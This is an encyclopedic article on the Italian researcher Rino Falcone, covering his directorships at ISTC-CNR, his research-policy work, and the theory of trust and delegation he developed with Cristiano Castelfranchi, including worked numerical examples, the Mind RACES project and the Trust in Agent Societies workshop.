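# Rino Falcone: career and research on trust between people and machines

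## Who is Rino Falcone, and how did a physicist come to direct a cognitive science institute?

Rino (Rosario) Falcone is an Italian physicist and artificial intelligence researcher at the Institute of Cognitive Sciences and Technologies in Rome, part of Italy's National Research Council (CNR). He is best known for the theory of trust and delegation he developed with the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi, which they set out in their 2010 book *Trust Theory*. He directed the institute for a total of nearly ten years between 2011 and 2025 and has advised two Italian research ministers.

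Falcone studies agents, which are people, programs or robots that act in pursuit of goals. Examples include a traveller, the software that books the traveller's hotel, and the robot that carries the bags. A multi-agent system is a set of agents that interact, cooperate or compete in a shared environment. Most of Falcone's work concerns what happens when one agent has to rely on another.

The institute (ISTC-CNR) is the successor to the council's Institute of Psychology. The letterhead of its internal order *Nomina membro CdI* (2025) lists offices in Rome, Catania, Trento and Padua. Its projects range well beyond psychology, so a physicist who programs is less unusual there than the name might suggest. CNR's *Institute of cognitive sciences and technologies (ISTC)* page lists work on ontology (formal descriptions of the kinds of things in a domain), artificial intelligence for factories, computational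 neuroscience, language, and the psychology of social institutions.

### From spoken sentences to plans

Falcone's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a physics degree from La Sapienza university in Rome and publications from 1987 onward. The earliest are about getting computers to understand spoken Italian. He wrote several as reports for the Fondazione Ugo Bordoni, a telecommunications research foundation, including one on MORPH-DEVIL and SINT-DEVIL, two systems that analysed the word forms and syntax of Italian sentences. He also worked in the voice laboratory of the computer maker Olivetti, though his ISTC-CNR profile does not give a date.

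The best-documented piece of this early work is a paper on parsing for a 1988 computational linguistics conference in Budapest. In parsing, a program works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. A common tool is the chart parser, which stores every partial phrase it finds in a table (the chart) so that it never has to analyse the same stretch of words twice. Chart parsers usually work from left to right, which suits typed text. In speech, however, the recogniser may identify the fifth word more reliably than the first, and a parser that must start with the first word then bases the rest of its analysis on an unreliable one.

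In *Island Parsing and Bidirectional Charts*, Stock, Falcone and Insinnamo proposed starting instead from "islands", the words the recogniser has identified most reliably, wherever they fall in the sentence. The parser works outward from each island in both directions, joining neighbouring words into phrases where the grammar permits. When it reaches a gap, it uses the grammar to predict what could fill it. Suppose the recogniser is sure only of *gatto* (cat) and *topo* (mouse) in the Italian for "the cat chases a mouse". The word before *gatto* is probably an article, and because the noun is masculine and singular, there are only a few likely candidates, such as *il* and *un*. A verb probably comes somewhere between the two nouns. The recogniser can then recheck the unclear stretches of sound against a much shorter list of words. Even if some gaps remain, the parser has analysed as much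 of the sentence as it could.

A parser that works in two directions can reach the same phrase by several routes and repeat work. Satta and Stock (1991), in *A Tabular Method for Island-Driven Context-Free Grammar Parsing*, later gave an algorithm that avoids these redundant partial analyses and can still start anywhere. Falcone took a more practical approach. Di Carlo and Falcone (1990), in *A blackboard architecture for a word hypothesizer and a chart parser interaction*, used the chart as a shared "blackboard" where the module that guesses words and the module that parses them worked asynchronously on the same uncertain material.

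The 1988 paper lists Falcone's affiliation as the CNR's Institute of Psychology, so he was among psychologists more than twenty years before he ran their institute. He kept writing reports for the Fondazione Ugo Bordoni until 1992. His first sustained experience of research administration came from 1989 to 1995, when he was secretary of the committee that steered a large CNR programme on information systems and parallel computing. He assisted the programme's director and stood in for the management at meetings in Italy and abroad.

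His subject changed abruptly in 1993. Castelfranchi co-authored none of the nineteen publications that Falcone lists before that year, but eight of the nine from 1993. All eight concern plan recognition, which means inferring people's goals from their actions. They centre on a program called CHAPLIN, for "CHart Applied to PLan INference". As the name shows, much of the earlier work carried over, because a plan divides into actions somewhat as a sentence divides into phrases, and an observer of either usually has to fill in missing pieces. By 1994 the two were extending the method to plans that involve several agents, and by 1996 they were writing about delegation.

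### Directing the institute

Falcone led the Institute of Psychology's project on social simulation from 1996 to 2000, and sat on ISTC-CNR's elected committee from 2002 to 2008. Between 2004 and 2007 he coordinated Mind RACES, a European project on artificial systems that anticipate events, with a budget of about 2.2 million euros across all its partners. On 1 January 2010 he became a *dirigente di ricerca*, the top research grade at the CNR. English versions of his biography translate this rank as "director of research", which is easy to mistake for the directorship of the institute, a post he took up a year and a half later.

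| Period | Director of ISTC-CNR | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2011 to 30 September 2013 | Rino Falcone | Acting |
| 1 October 2013 to 30 September 2017 | Rino Falcone | Full |
| 1 October 2017 to 18 November 2019 | Rino Falcone | Acting |
| 18 November 2019 to November 2023 | Aldo Gangemi | Full |
| 20 November 2023 to spring 2025 | Rino Falcone | Acting |
| From 1 May 2025 | Tiziana Catarci | Full |

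Falcone spent almost six of his years in charge as acting director (*facente funzione*), doing the job while the post had no regular holder, largely because the CNR was slow to fill it. According to the CNR's order on his first successor, Aldo Gangemi, the council opened the competition in July 2018, more than nine months after Falcone's full term had run out. Its board chose Gangemi, a professor at the University of Bologna, in May 2019, and he started in November.

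The next search went worse. The council opened it in July 2023, too late to have a new director in place when Gangemi's four years ended, and named Falcone acting director again in an order of 10 November, CNR's *Dott. Rosario Falcone* (2023). According to the board's decision of May 2024, CNR's *Bando di selezione del Direttore dell’Istituto di Scienze e Tecnologie della Cognizione* (2024), a reserve member of the examining committee was later interviewed as a candidate for the job, so the council's recruitment office annulled the committee's proceedings in March 2024. The board then approved a new competition and asked the office to check reserve members for conflicts of interest as well.

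Falcone stayed on in the meantime under further orders that the council issued in July 2024 and January 2025. After the second competition, the council appointed Catarci on 14 April 2025, in a decision published as CNR's *Prof.ssa Tiziana Catarci* (2025). Her *Curriculum Vitae* gives 1 May as the start of her directorship, so Falcone's last term must have ended around then. Catarci is a professor of computer engineering who works mainly on databases and human–computer interaction. According to Sapienza University of Rome's *Tiziana Catarci*, she has been president of the Italian Society for the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence since 2024.

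### Research policy

Falcone criticized the government's research policy before he went into government himself. In 2002 he wrote for a science news agency on why scientists could not accept the government's reform of research. A year later he published an article on the Osservatorio sulla ricerca ("observatory on research"), which he presented as a challenge for the national scientific community, and in 2006 he contributed a chapter drawing on the observatory's experience. He also wrote for newspapers, usually with the physicist Carlo Bernardini and other scientists. In April 2005 they wrote in *Europa* that Letizia Moratti, the research minister in Silvio Berlusconi's government, had made deep cuts to research and that Romano Prodi would have to repair the damage. In September, in *La Stampa*, they objected to measuring basic science in marketing terms. A piece in *l'Unità* on 13 April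 2006, days after Prodi's coalition won the general election, made reviving research the first priority.

From June 2006 to April 2008, Falcone advised Fabio Mussi, the new government's minister for universities and research, on scientific research. He chaired working groups at the ministry and helped prepare Italy's part in the European Union's seventh research funding programme. He also advised parliamentary bodies on a law to reform the public research institutions and worked on the launch of a national plan for large research facilities.

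Falcone's most lasting contribution from those years may be his work on defining the "search committee" method for choosing the heads of Italy's public research bodies. A panel of experts screens the candidates, and the minister can now appoint only someone on its shortlist. According to Falcone, the presidents of the CNR itself, the space agency and the national institutes for astrophysics, geophysics and metrology were later chosen this way, as was the head of the Anton Dohrn zoological station in Naples. It is hard to tell from his CV how much of the design was his own.

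Maria Chiara Carrozza, then the minister, later named Falcone to a five-member selection committee that a 2009 decree had provided for. The other members were Fabio Beltram, Dario Braga, the biologist Elena Cattaneo and the particle physicist Fabiola Gianotti. ISTC-CNR dates this work to 2013–2015. The committee drew up lists of three names for one board seat each at the zoological station and the astrophysics institute, and for the presidency of the metrology institute. Carrozza afterwards became president of the CNR and signed the 2024 decision to rerun the search for an ISTC-CNR director.

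Falcone helped write the council's ten-year strategy in 2011 and 2012, first on a commission of sixteen experts and then on a drafting committee of four. He joined working groups on its scientific planning in 2016 and on its regulations in 2017. In January 2021 a second minister, Gaetano Manfredi, made him an adviser. Manfredi left office the following month when the government changed, so Falcone probably had little time to accomplish anything in the role. The institute's profile of him mentions only the post under Mussi.

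### Teaching and publications

The subjects Falcone taught changed along with his research. Between 1993 and 1996 he gave seminars on natural language processing at the University of Siena, fifteen hours a year, as part of Castelfranchi's courses on psycholinguistics and cognitive psychology. He lectured there on intelligent agents in 1996–1997 and on the basic methods of artificial intelligence the following year. From 2015 to at least 2023 he ran a course on the social psychology of online relationships at UNINETTUNO, an Italian distance-learning university, for master's students of cognitive processes and technologies.

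Counts of his publications vary. Falcone's CV, which runs to early 2024, lists 250 numbered items. CNR's own archive held 188 records under *FALCONE, ROSARIO* in August 2026. The institute's profile of him lists more than 180 conference and journal articles, a figure ISTC-CNR was already using in April 2024.

Much of the gap comes from what each list includes. The CV covers nearly everything he has written, including eight internal reports for the Fondazione Ugo Bordoni, four articles on artificial intelligence for a computer magazine in 1989, three newspaper pieces, and editorials and workshop reports. It also counts versions of the same work separately, so the island-parsing research appears as a report, as the Budapest conference paper and as a 1989 journal article. Two chapters are listed with a question mark in place of a year. The archive looks incomplete, with two records from 2026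 but none from 2025. Neither total is a good count of distinct pieces of research, which must be well below 250.

Citations are a better measure of how widely other researchers have used the work. In early 2024 Falcone reported 6,550 citations on Google Scholar and an h-index of 35, meaning that 35 of his publications had at least 35 citations each. Google Scholar counts theses and preprints as well as journal articles, so its figures are generally higher than those of more selective databases.

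## What did Falcone and Castelfranchi work out about delegation and trust?

Cristiano Castelfranchi, born in Rome in 1944, had been a researcher at the Institute of Psychology for more than twenty years when he and Falcone began to publish together. According to Castelfranchi's *Curriculum Vitae*, he had a degree in humanities and based his psychology on a precise definition of a goal as a representation of a future state of the world that guides what an agent does.

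Falcone and Castelfranchi's joint work began with the plan-recognition program CHAPLIN. In *Plan Recognition For Explanation* (1993), they argued that explaining an event involving agents requires understanding what the agents did, why, and what followed. They also used CHAPLIN to compare the plans people had agreed on with the plans they carried out. In August 1994, at a conference in Beijing, they presented a theory of how a plan for one agent becomes a plan for several.

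If a traveller's plan includes a step that a porter will carry out, the traveller needs some view of what the porter can and will do, whether or not the porter has agreed to anything. Falcone and Castelfranchi called this relation delegation and published on it repeatedly from 1996. In *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (1998), they explained why computer scientists needed a theory of it. One common definition of a software agent, a program that does tasks on someone's behalf, already assumes delegation. How much autonomy an agent has depends on what its client has delegated, and cooperation requires one party to hand over a goal and another to take it on.

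### Delegation and help

Suppose Anna has forgotten her office key. She knows that Bruno unlocks the building at eight every morning, so she waits by the door. This is weak delegation, because Bruno has agreed to nothing and may not know she is there. In mild delegation, which appears in later versions of the theory, Anna still has no agreement with Bruno but prompts him to act. She might message him about fresh pastries so that he comes in early. In strong delegation, she asks him to come and open the door, and he agrees.

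In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999) listed what Anna must want and believe even in the weak case. She wants the door open, believes that Bruno can open it, believes that he will do so in time, and prefers to get in that way. They treated these four conditions as her trust in Bruno. When she decides to rely on him, she adds two goals, which are to get in through his action and not to open the door herself. In strong delegation, which they called "strict", Anna and Bruno must both know what she wants, that he can do it, and that he has committed himself to doing it for her.

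A client also chooses how much of the task to specify. In closed delegation, the client specifies every step and the helper only executes them. In open delegation, the client names a result and leaves the method to the helper. Falcone and Castelfranchi thought some openness was unavoidable, because clients often lack up-to-date knowledge of the place where the work happens, and because any autonomous agent has to monitor and adapt its own actions. When a client uses open delegation for part of a larger plan, the client may not know how the helper does that part and the helper may not know the rest, so they can carry out a plan that nobody knows in full.

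Falcone and Castelfranchi also classified the helper's choices by how far they depart from the request. In the invented example below, a client with an afternoon meeting in Milan asks an assistant to book her on the 9:00 train there.

| Level of help | What the helper does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Exactly what the client asked | Books the 9:00 train |
| Overhelp | More than the client asked, without changing her plan | Books the 9:00 train and a hotel for the night |
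| Critical help | Achieves the result she wanted by other means | Books the 9:30 because the 9:00 is not running |
| Critical overhelp | Changes the means and also does more | Books the 9:30 and a hotel |
| Hypercritical help | Serves an interest she overlooked, at the expense of the result she asked for | Books no train and moves the meeting online, because she has a hospital appointment that morning |

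Help that goes beyond the literal request gives the client something other than what she expected. Falcone and Castelfranchi called the resulting clashes "collaborative conflicts" because they arise from the helper's wish to help. Most clients welcome the initiative, and many expect it. But if a colleague had planned to meet the client on the 9:00 train, the new booking spoils a part of the plan that the assistant didn't know about. The client may also doubt that the later train will get her there in time, or feel that an assistant should never move her meetings.

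### What trust consists of

Falcone and Castelfranchi argued that clients delegate according to which of an assistant's abilities they trust. A client who lets an assistant replan her journey has to trust the assistant's judgement as well as the assistant's ability to use a booking site. A client who keeps control of the planning, or insists on checking the result, trusts the assistant with only some parts of the job. A theory of delegation therefore needed a theory of trust that could distinguish between those parts.

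Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998) presented a theory of trust in *Principles of Trust for MAS*, at a conference on multi-agent systems (MAS) in Paris. They started from people's reliance on objects and tools and worked up to trust based on morality and reputation. In 2000 the paper was one of 305 nominees for the Millennium Project, an effort by the University of Minnesota's Center for Cognitive Sciences to choose the top hundred works in the history of cognitive science. Falcone lists the nomination among his honours but does not say whether the paper made the final hundred.

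In *Transitivity in Trust*, Falcone and Castelfranchi treat trust as a relation among five things: a trustor, a trustee, a task, the trustor's goal and the context. "Anna trusts Bruno" is therefore incomplete without saying what she trusts him to do, what she wants out of it and in what circumstances. In some contexts, such as a school, people may trust a stranger only because they trust the setting, as ISTC-CNR notes in *What is the glue that sticks us together?*

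The trustor must be able to have goals and beliefs, though the trustee can be as simple as a tool. When the trustee is a person, the trustor's main beliefs are about his competence (he can do the task), willingness (he intends to do it and will not change his mind) and opportunity (nothing outside his control will stop him). She must also believe that she needs him, or at least that she is better off relying on him. Castelfranchi and Falcone added that she should believe he is confident of his own ability, since it is hard to trust someone who lacks that confidence.

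Someone can hold all these beliefs and still decide against relying on the trustee because the risk is too great. Castelfranchi and Falcone disagreed with the psychologist Morton Deutsch, who had confined trust to cases where a person stands to lose more than they could gain. They thought that lending someone a pen and lending someone a house both require trust, in different amounts. They argued that trust comes in degrees, although the decision to rely on someone is all or nothing.

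### Putting a number on trust

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, gave each belief a strength between 0 and 1, its "degree of credibility" (DoC). Multiplying the strengths gives the degree of trust (DoT) that a trustor X has in a trustee Y for a task τ:

DoT = DoC(opportunity) × DoC(ability) × DoC(willingness)

They defined the last term, *WillDo*, as the strength of X's belief that Y intends to act multiplied by the strength of X's belief that Y will persist. Because the terms are multiplied, one very weak belief makes the degree of trust very low. For example, X's degree of trust in a superb surgeon who refuses to operate would be near zero.

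To decide whether to delegate, the trustor weighs success and failure by how likely she thinks they are, and compares the result with her alternatives. When the only alternative is to do the task herself, she should delegate if

DoT × S + (1 − DoT) × F > DoT′ × S′ + (1 − DoT′) × F′

where S and F are the values of success and failure if she delegates. The terms with a prime mark are the same quantities if she acts herself, so DoT′ is her trust in herself.

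In an invented example, a baker has to get a wedding cake across town and can hire a courier or drive it herself. She rates the courier's opportunity at 0.9 (the roads are clear), his ability at 0.8 and his willingness at 0.9. Multiplying these gives a degree of trust of 0.648. A successful delivery by courier is worth 10 to her and a failed one −5, so delegating is worth 0.648 × 10 − 0.352 × 5 = 4.72. She puts her own chance of success at 0.7. Driving takes her away from the shop, so success is worth 8, but she saves the courier's fee, so failure is worth −4. Driving is therefore worth 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 4 = 4.4, which is less than delegating, so she hires the courier.

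If the courier then gets a better-paid offer and his willingness drops to 0.7, the degree of trust falls to 0.504. Delegating is now worth 2.56, so the baker should drive. Another courier who was less skilled (0.7) and fairly willing (0.8) would also have a degree of trust of 0.504, and hiring him would be worth the same 2.56.

Castelfranchi and Falcone's model includes a threshold of acceptable damage that can rule out an option regardless of its expected value. They included it because a person may find some possible damage intolerable, however unlikely it is and however large the reward. The baker, for example, might refuse to use any courier for her own daughter's wedding.

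### Is trust more than a probability?

The 2000 paper challenged a view common in economics and game theory. The sociologist Diego Gambetta had proposed in 1988 that trusting someone means thinking them likely enough to do something helpful, or at least harmless, for cooperation to be worth considering. The economist Oliver Williamson argued that if trust is only a judgement of risk, as such definitions imply, economists already have words for it and should stop speaking of trust in commerce.

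Castelfranchi and Falcone agreed that Williamson would be right if Gambetta were right. Their reply began with a case Williamson had discussed, in which a girl accepts an escort and may be in danger of assault. They imagined her anxious father asking his son about the young man. The father would ask about the man's character, morals and upbringing rather than the probability of an assault, and would have no interest in his artistic talent or the colour of his car. A bare probability does not explain why some facts matter and others do not, or why a promise, a contract or some training should change the probability.

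A baker who knew only that her trust in each courier was 0.504 would know that she shouldn't hire either man, but not how to change that. If she also knows her separate beliefs about their ability and willingness, she can choose a remedy. A bonus that brought the first courier's willingness back to 0.9 would restore her trust to 0.648. Training that raised his ability from 0.8 to 0.9 would bring it only to 0.567, which makes hiring him worth about 3.5, still less than driving. For the second courier, training that raised his ability to 0.9 would be enough to make hiring him worthwhile, but a bonus that raised his willingness to 0.9 would not.

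So Falcone and Castelfranchi were right about remedies. They also claimed that people may decide differently even when the overall probability of success is the same. For example, someone may rely on a trusted friend in difficult conditions but not on a doubtful stranger in easy ones. The expected-value rule cannot produce that difference, because it uses only the overall probability. It would need an extra condition, such as a minimum level of trust in the person.

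A defender of Gambetta could also reply that the baker now has three probabilities instead of one. Castelfranchi and Falcone themselves described the strength of a belief as partly a subjective probability. Their argument works well against a single unexplained number, but it is much weaker against a probabilistic model that has the same parts.

Separating trust into these parts also helps explain when it can pass from one person to another. Falcone and Castelfranchi considered a patient who trusts a doctor, who in turn trusts a mechanic. The patient has reason to trust the mechanic only if she thinks the doctor is a good judge of mechanics, and garages may regularly cheat even a good doctor. If the doctor does judge well, the patient can still rely more on the mechanic's competence than on the mechanic's willingness. A mechanic who takes care over the doctor's car out of friendship doesn't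 have that reason to take care over the patient's, but one who does it for the money will probably treat a new customer just as well. If the patient knew only that the doctor's trust in the mechanic was 0.9, she could not tell which motive the mechanic had.

But these beliefs are hard to measure, and small errors can change the decision. In the baker's example, a willingness of 0.87 instead of 0.9 would make driving the better choice, and nobody can judge a courier's willingness that precisely. Castelfranchi and Falcone held that a single probability is no better, because it must also come from beliefs about the trustee and is arbitrary without them. This is a fair reply to anyone who prefers one number, but it does not make the three numbers more accurate. People form beliefs about a trustee from experience, observation, reasoning, stereotypes and reputation, and should stop gathering evidence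 when more of it would not be worth the effort.

Multiplying them is also a problem because it assumes that the beliefs are independent. Castelfranchi and Falcone pointed out in the same paper that trusting people's abilities includes trusting them to create opportunities and cope with obstacles, so ability and opportunity must overlap. In *Transitivity in Trust* they replaced the product with an unspecified function, requiring only that stronger beliefs not produce weaker trust. This avoids assuming independence, but the function is too loosely defined to produce a figure like 4.72.

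*A non-reductionist Approach to Trust*, by Castelfranchi, Falcone and Lorini, uses a formal logic instead of numbers. The logic separates certain beliefs from merely plausible ones and lets a trustor compare agents. Hübner, Ben-Naim and colleagues, including Castelfranchi, also built a qualitative model on the theory, arguing that numerical models lose important properties of trust and reputation. Falcone kept using numbers, which he needed for the simulations he and his colleagues later ran.

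### Monitoring and autonomy

In *Trust and control*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) argued that checking up on people can increase trust, even though it is often a sign of distrust. They separated trust in the trustee from trust in the whole arrangement, which includes any checks and safeguards around the trustee. On this view, a contract or a camera moves some trust from the person to the circumstances rather than replacing it.

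They distinguished two purposes of control. "Pushing or influencing" control is meant to prevent mistakes and violations, as when a courier drives more carefully because he knows the baker can follow the van on a map. "Safety, correction, or adjustment" control is used after something has gone wrong, to prevent the damage.

The baker's example shows that trust in a person can fall while trust in the outcome rises. Suppose she telephones the courier at every stage, and he resents it so much that his willingness drops from 0.9 to 0.8. Her trust in him, ability times willingness, falls from 0.72 to 0.64. With opportunity still at 0.9, he would now succeed unaided with a probability of 0.576. But if her calls let her catch and fix half of the failures, the probability that the cake arrives rises from 0.648 to 0.788. Delegating is then worth 6.82, minus whatever the calls cost her.

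The calls could also have raised her trust in the courier by making him more willing or more effective. Whether they raise or lower it depends on the circumstances. Falcone and Castelfranchi observed in *Transitivity in Trust* that people may try harder, out of pride or commitment, because someone relies on them. A client who checks constantly may lose that extra effort as well as her own time.

A client can change more than the level of supervision while the work is under way. In *The human in the loop of a delegated agent*, Falcone and Castelfranchi (2001) called the general problem adjustable social autonomy. Much of the earlier discussion of adjustable autonomy concerned how far a person should loosen or tighten control over a machine. In their account, the helper can also increase or reduce its own autonomy. A courier whose satnav is broken might ask the baker for a route, which reduces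 his autonomy. If he finds the bridge closed, he might choose another way without asking, which increases it. Both changes can serve the client, and Falcone later built the same choices into robots.

*Trust Theory* (2010) brought this work together. Castelfranchi and Falcone wanted a general theory of trust that covered feelings and social relations as well as beliefs, and they described information technology as just one field of application. They valued artificial intelligence mainly as a method, because programming an agent forces a theorist to specify its beliefs and goals exactly. They hoped this precision would help sort out what they called a "babel" of competing definitions of trust.

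## How did he build a research group and a community around trust?

Falcone coordinates the Trust Theory and Technology group (T3), one of 23 groups and laboratories listed by ISTC-CNR. The group grew out of his partnership with Castelfranchi, and most of its younger members came to the institute on research fellowships that he funded from larger projects. The wider community formed mainly around a workshop that he helped start in 1998.

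### The T3 group

T3 studies what it means to trust a technology. According to ISTC-CNR's *In machines we trust?*, the group distinguishes trust from security. Encryption and biometric checks can make an online exchange safe, but trusting the other party means seeing that they might cheat and going ahead anyway. T3 also holds that users need a way to measure a machine's trustworthiness, especially as machines become more autonomous. The group therefore builds computational models that include risk, both for people dealing with machines and for artificial agents dealing with each other.

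The contrast between trust and security is too sharp. By Castelfranchi and Falcone's own account of control, a shopper who pays by card without thinking about fraud still trusts the bank and its systems. She also runs a risk, even if she doesn't notice it.

Little of the group's funding came from projects about trust. The table shows what Falcone reports as the institute's share of the funding for five projects he led there.

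| Project | Years | Subject | Institute's share (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TICCA | 2001–2004 | Interactive and communicative agents | 300,000 |
| iTrust | 2002–2005 | A European working group on trust management | about 40,000 |
| Mind RACES | 2004–2007 | Anticipation in artificial systems | about 650,000 |
| PRISMA | 2012–2015 | Cloud computing for government | 1,072,000 |
| CLARA | 2014–2020 | Assessing natural risks | 1,080,000 |

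Giovanni Pezzulo was among the first researchers Falcone supported. He held a fellowship on social agents and adjustable autonomy from February 2002 to September 2004, and then another from Mind RACES, which also funded fellowships for Luca Tummolini, Michele Piunti and Gianluca Baldassarre. The project's *ISTC Research Group* also lists Emiliano Lorini, who worked with Castelfranchi and Falcone on their logic of trust.

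PRISMA and CLARA funded fellowships for younger researchers. Alessandro Sapienza held fellowships from both, Silvia Felletti from PRISMA, and Filippo Cantucci from CLARA. Sapienza, a computer engineer, earned his degree at the University of Catania in 2013 and his doctorate there in 2017, according to ISTC-CNR's *Alessandro Sapienza*. In 2018 he won a fixed-term post in Falcone's line of research, and he has since become Falcone's most frequent co-author after Castelfranchi. He works mainly on simulations and connected devices, while Cantucci works mainly on robots.

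### Mind RACES

The full name of Mind RACES was "from Reactive to Anticipatory Cognitive Embodied Systems". A reactive system responds to what is happening now, while an anticipatory one also prepares for what is likely to happen next. Falcone (2004) introduced the project in *Mind RACES* at a meeting in Bled, Slovenia, and argued that robots and other devices needed anticipation to be successfully autonomous in changing surroundings.

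Falcone coordinated eight partners, including the universities of Lund and Würzburg, the New Bulgarian University and a Swiss team under the machine-learning researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. The partners brought together psychologists, roboticists and emotion specialists, who had different ideas of what anticipation was.

One definition Falcone presented came from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who described an anticipatory system as one that has a model of itself or its surroundings and changes what it does now because of what the model predicts. Falcone called this kind of anticipation explicit when the system represents the future event, as a person does when making a plan, and implicit when it does not. For example, a grasshopper that jumps at a rustle escapes a predator before it strikes, but need not picture the predator.

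*Endowing Artificial Systems with Anticipatory Capabilities* (Pezzulo, Butz and colleagues, 2008) described fourteen of the project's case studies, which used simulated or real robots. In one, a robotic arm had to catch a plastic toy fish moving in a circle. About half a second passed between the camera's image and the command to the motors, so the arm would miss if it reached for the fish where the camera had seen it. At ten centimetres a second, for example, the fish would be five centimetres further on. The researchers gave the arm a program that learned the fish's motion from stored observations and predicted its position, and the arm could then catch it.

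Another system, SURE REACH, controlled a simulated arm with three joints. It first made random movements, much as a baby does, and learned which posture followed from each combination of posture and motor command. It could then work backwards from a target to the commands that would reach it. Because it stored many ways of reaching the same point, it could go around an obstacle or compensate for a broken joint. A third system used random exploration to build a map of a maze for a robot vehicle. The map linked places by the movement needed to get between them, so two places could be neighbours even if they looked very different.

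Pezzulo and colleagues reported that anticipation beat reaction in all fourteen studies. But they had set out to collect success stories, so the result doesn't show how often anticipation fails to help. The toy fish was also an easy case because it kept to a regular path. Prediction would be much less useful with a fish that changed direction at random.

According to the project's official description on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, it would bring a "breakthrough" in several areas and European leadership in the field. The case studies support the more modest conclusion that particular kinds of prediction improve performance on particular tasks. For Falcone, prediction was also closely related to trust, because a person who delegates a task acts on a prediction of what someone else will do. With Piunti and Castelfranchi, he wrote about agents that become cautious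 in risky surroundings and about surprise as a shortcut to anticipation.

### The trust workshop

On 9 May 1998, Castelfranchi, Falcone, Babak Sadighi Firozabadi and Yao-Hua Tan held a workshop called "Deception, Fraud and Trust in Agent Societies" in Minneapolis, as part of a conference on autonomous agents. In their report on the workshop, *The challenge of trust*, Falcone and Firozabadi (1999) name Castelfranchi and Tan as its chairs, while Falcone's CV lists all four organisers as co-chairs.

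The organisers expected networks to fill with software agents that bought, sold and negotiated for people, and thought that most models of such agents ignored cheating. They wanted to know what it means to trust an agent, which of its features justify that trust, and which features of the environment make it safe to rely on any agent. They also asked why and how agents deceive each other. Computer scientists attended, along with philosophers of law, game theorists, psychologists and business researchers.

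The logician Robert Demolombe divided trust in a source of information into four beliefs. Suppose a driver (*x*) relies on a road service (*y*) to learn whether a road is flooded (*p*). In the formulas below, K*ₓ* means "*x* strongly believes that", B*ᵧ* means "*y* believes that", and I*ᵧₓ* means "*y* informs *x* that".

| The driver trusts the service's | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Sincerity | K*ₓ*(I*ᵧₓp* → B*ᵧp*) | If it reports a flood, it believes there is one |
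| Credibility | K*ₓ*(B*ᵧp* → *p*) | If it believes there is a flood, there is one |
| Vigilance | K*ₓ*(*p* → B*ᵧp*) | If there is a flood, it knows |
| Co-operativity | K*ₓ*(B*ᵧp* → I*ᵧₓp*) | If it believes there is a flood, it tells her |

The first two beliefs let the driver conclude from a warning that the road is flooded. The other two let her conclude from silence that the road is clear, because the service would have detected a flood and told her. If a service never raises a false alarm but misses half of all floods, she should trust its warnings but not its silence. Like Castelfranchi and Falcone's separate beliefs about ability and willingness, Demolombe's division lets a trustor identify exactly what to doubt.

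Firozabadi and the philosopher Andrew Jones argued that deception depends on trust. A liar sends a message he does not believe, and succeeds only if the victim takes it as good enough evidence. If he misjudges how far she trusts him, the lie fails. Ganzaroli, Lee and Firozabadi argued that when two trading firms distrust each other, they add checks, but then someone has to check the checkers, and so on without end. At some level the firms have to trust someone, unless the remaining risk is negligible.

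When Castelfranchi and Falcone presented their theory, they met the objection that people who delegate want a contract to protect them and do not want to trust anyone. They replied that a contract adds a third party. The client then trusts an authority to monitor the work and punish violations, and trusts the other side to keep its promise because it is honest or because it respects or fears that authority.

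Elofson described experiments on trust in experts. An intelligent program inferred the rules behind an expert's decisions, and people trusted the expert more when those rules were available to them. Information about how the expert solved problems affected trust, but information about the problem itself did not.

Falcone and Firozabadi concluded that trust had attracted a large and varied group of researchers, while deception was still treated mostly as "a sort of game topic". In line with this, the workshop later dropped deception and fraud from its title. It was still "Deception, Fraud and Trust" in Falcone's listing for 2003, but from 2004 it was "Trust in Agent Societies".

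Falcone chaired or co-chaired sixteen of the workshop's first seventeen editions. The exception was 2005, when he was in charge of all the workshops at AAMAS, the host conference and the main international meeting on multi-agent systems. The workshop met every year until 2014 but apparently skipped 2015 and 2020, judging by the numbering of later editions. Falcone edited the proceedings of the 22nd edition, held in May 2021, with Dongxia Wang and Jie Zhang. Two of the papers that dblp lists under *TRUST 2021* came from his group, one on citizens' trust during the pandemic and one on robots' trust in themselves.

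The workshop series has probably ended. The latest proceedings listed on the computer science bibliography dblp's page *International Workshop on Trust in Agent Societies (TRUST)* are from 2021. The workshop is also missing from the 2022 conference programme in IFAAMAS's *Workshops*, the 2023 programme in AAMAS's *Workshops* and AAMAS's list for 2026. It may still have run in 2024 or 2025.

Researchers now discuss trust at other meetings. A workshop on explainable AI that has run at AAMAS since 2019 had added "Trustworthy" to its title by 2026. In 2023, Carolina Centeio Jorge, who had co-written a paper for the 2021 trust workshop, introduced a new workshop with Anna-Sophie Ulfert-Blank. *MULTITTRUST* (Centeio Jorge and Ulfert-Blank, 2023) described the workshop's subject as trust in teams of people and AI systems. This is narrower than the 1998 focus on agent societies.

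### Books and journals

Much of Falcone's editorial work also came from the workshop. With the computer scientist Munindar Singh and various others, he turned its papers into four books published between 2001 and 2008, beginning with *Trust in Cyber-societies*. In 2000, he and the other three founders edited a two-part special issue of *Applied Artificial Intelligence* on trust in agents. For journals of the Association for Computing Machinery, he edited a special section on trust in multi-agent systems with Singh in 2013 and another on trust and AI with four co-editors in 2019.

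His other edited books include *Agent Autonomy* (2003), *The Challenge of Anticipation* (2008), which came out of Mind RACES, and a 2012 collection of essays in Castelfranchi's honour. He also says he is on the editorial boards of *Computational Intelligence* and *Multiagent and Grid Systems*.

### Simulating trust

In 2004, Falcone, Pezzulo, Castelfranchi and Gianguglielmo Calvi began to test the trust model in simulations of contract nets, a standard way for software agents to share out work. One agent announces a task, others bid for it, and the first agent chooses a bidder. The researchers compared agents that chose with the full trust model against agents that used simpler methods. Falcone lists four papers on the subject from 2004 and 2005. In one, *Why a cognitive trustier perform better*, they argued that the full model worked better. In another, they linked successful delegation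 to trust in the environment as well as in the other agents.

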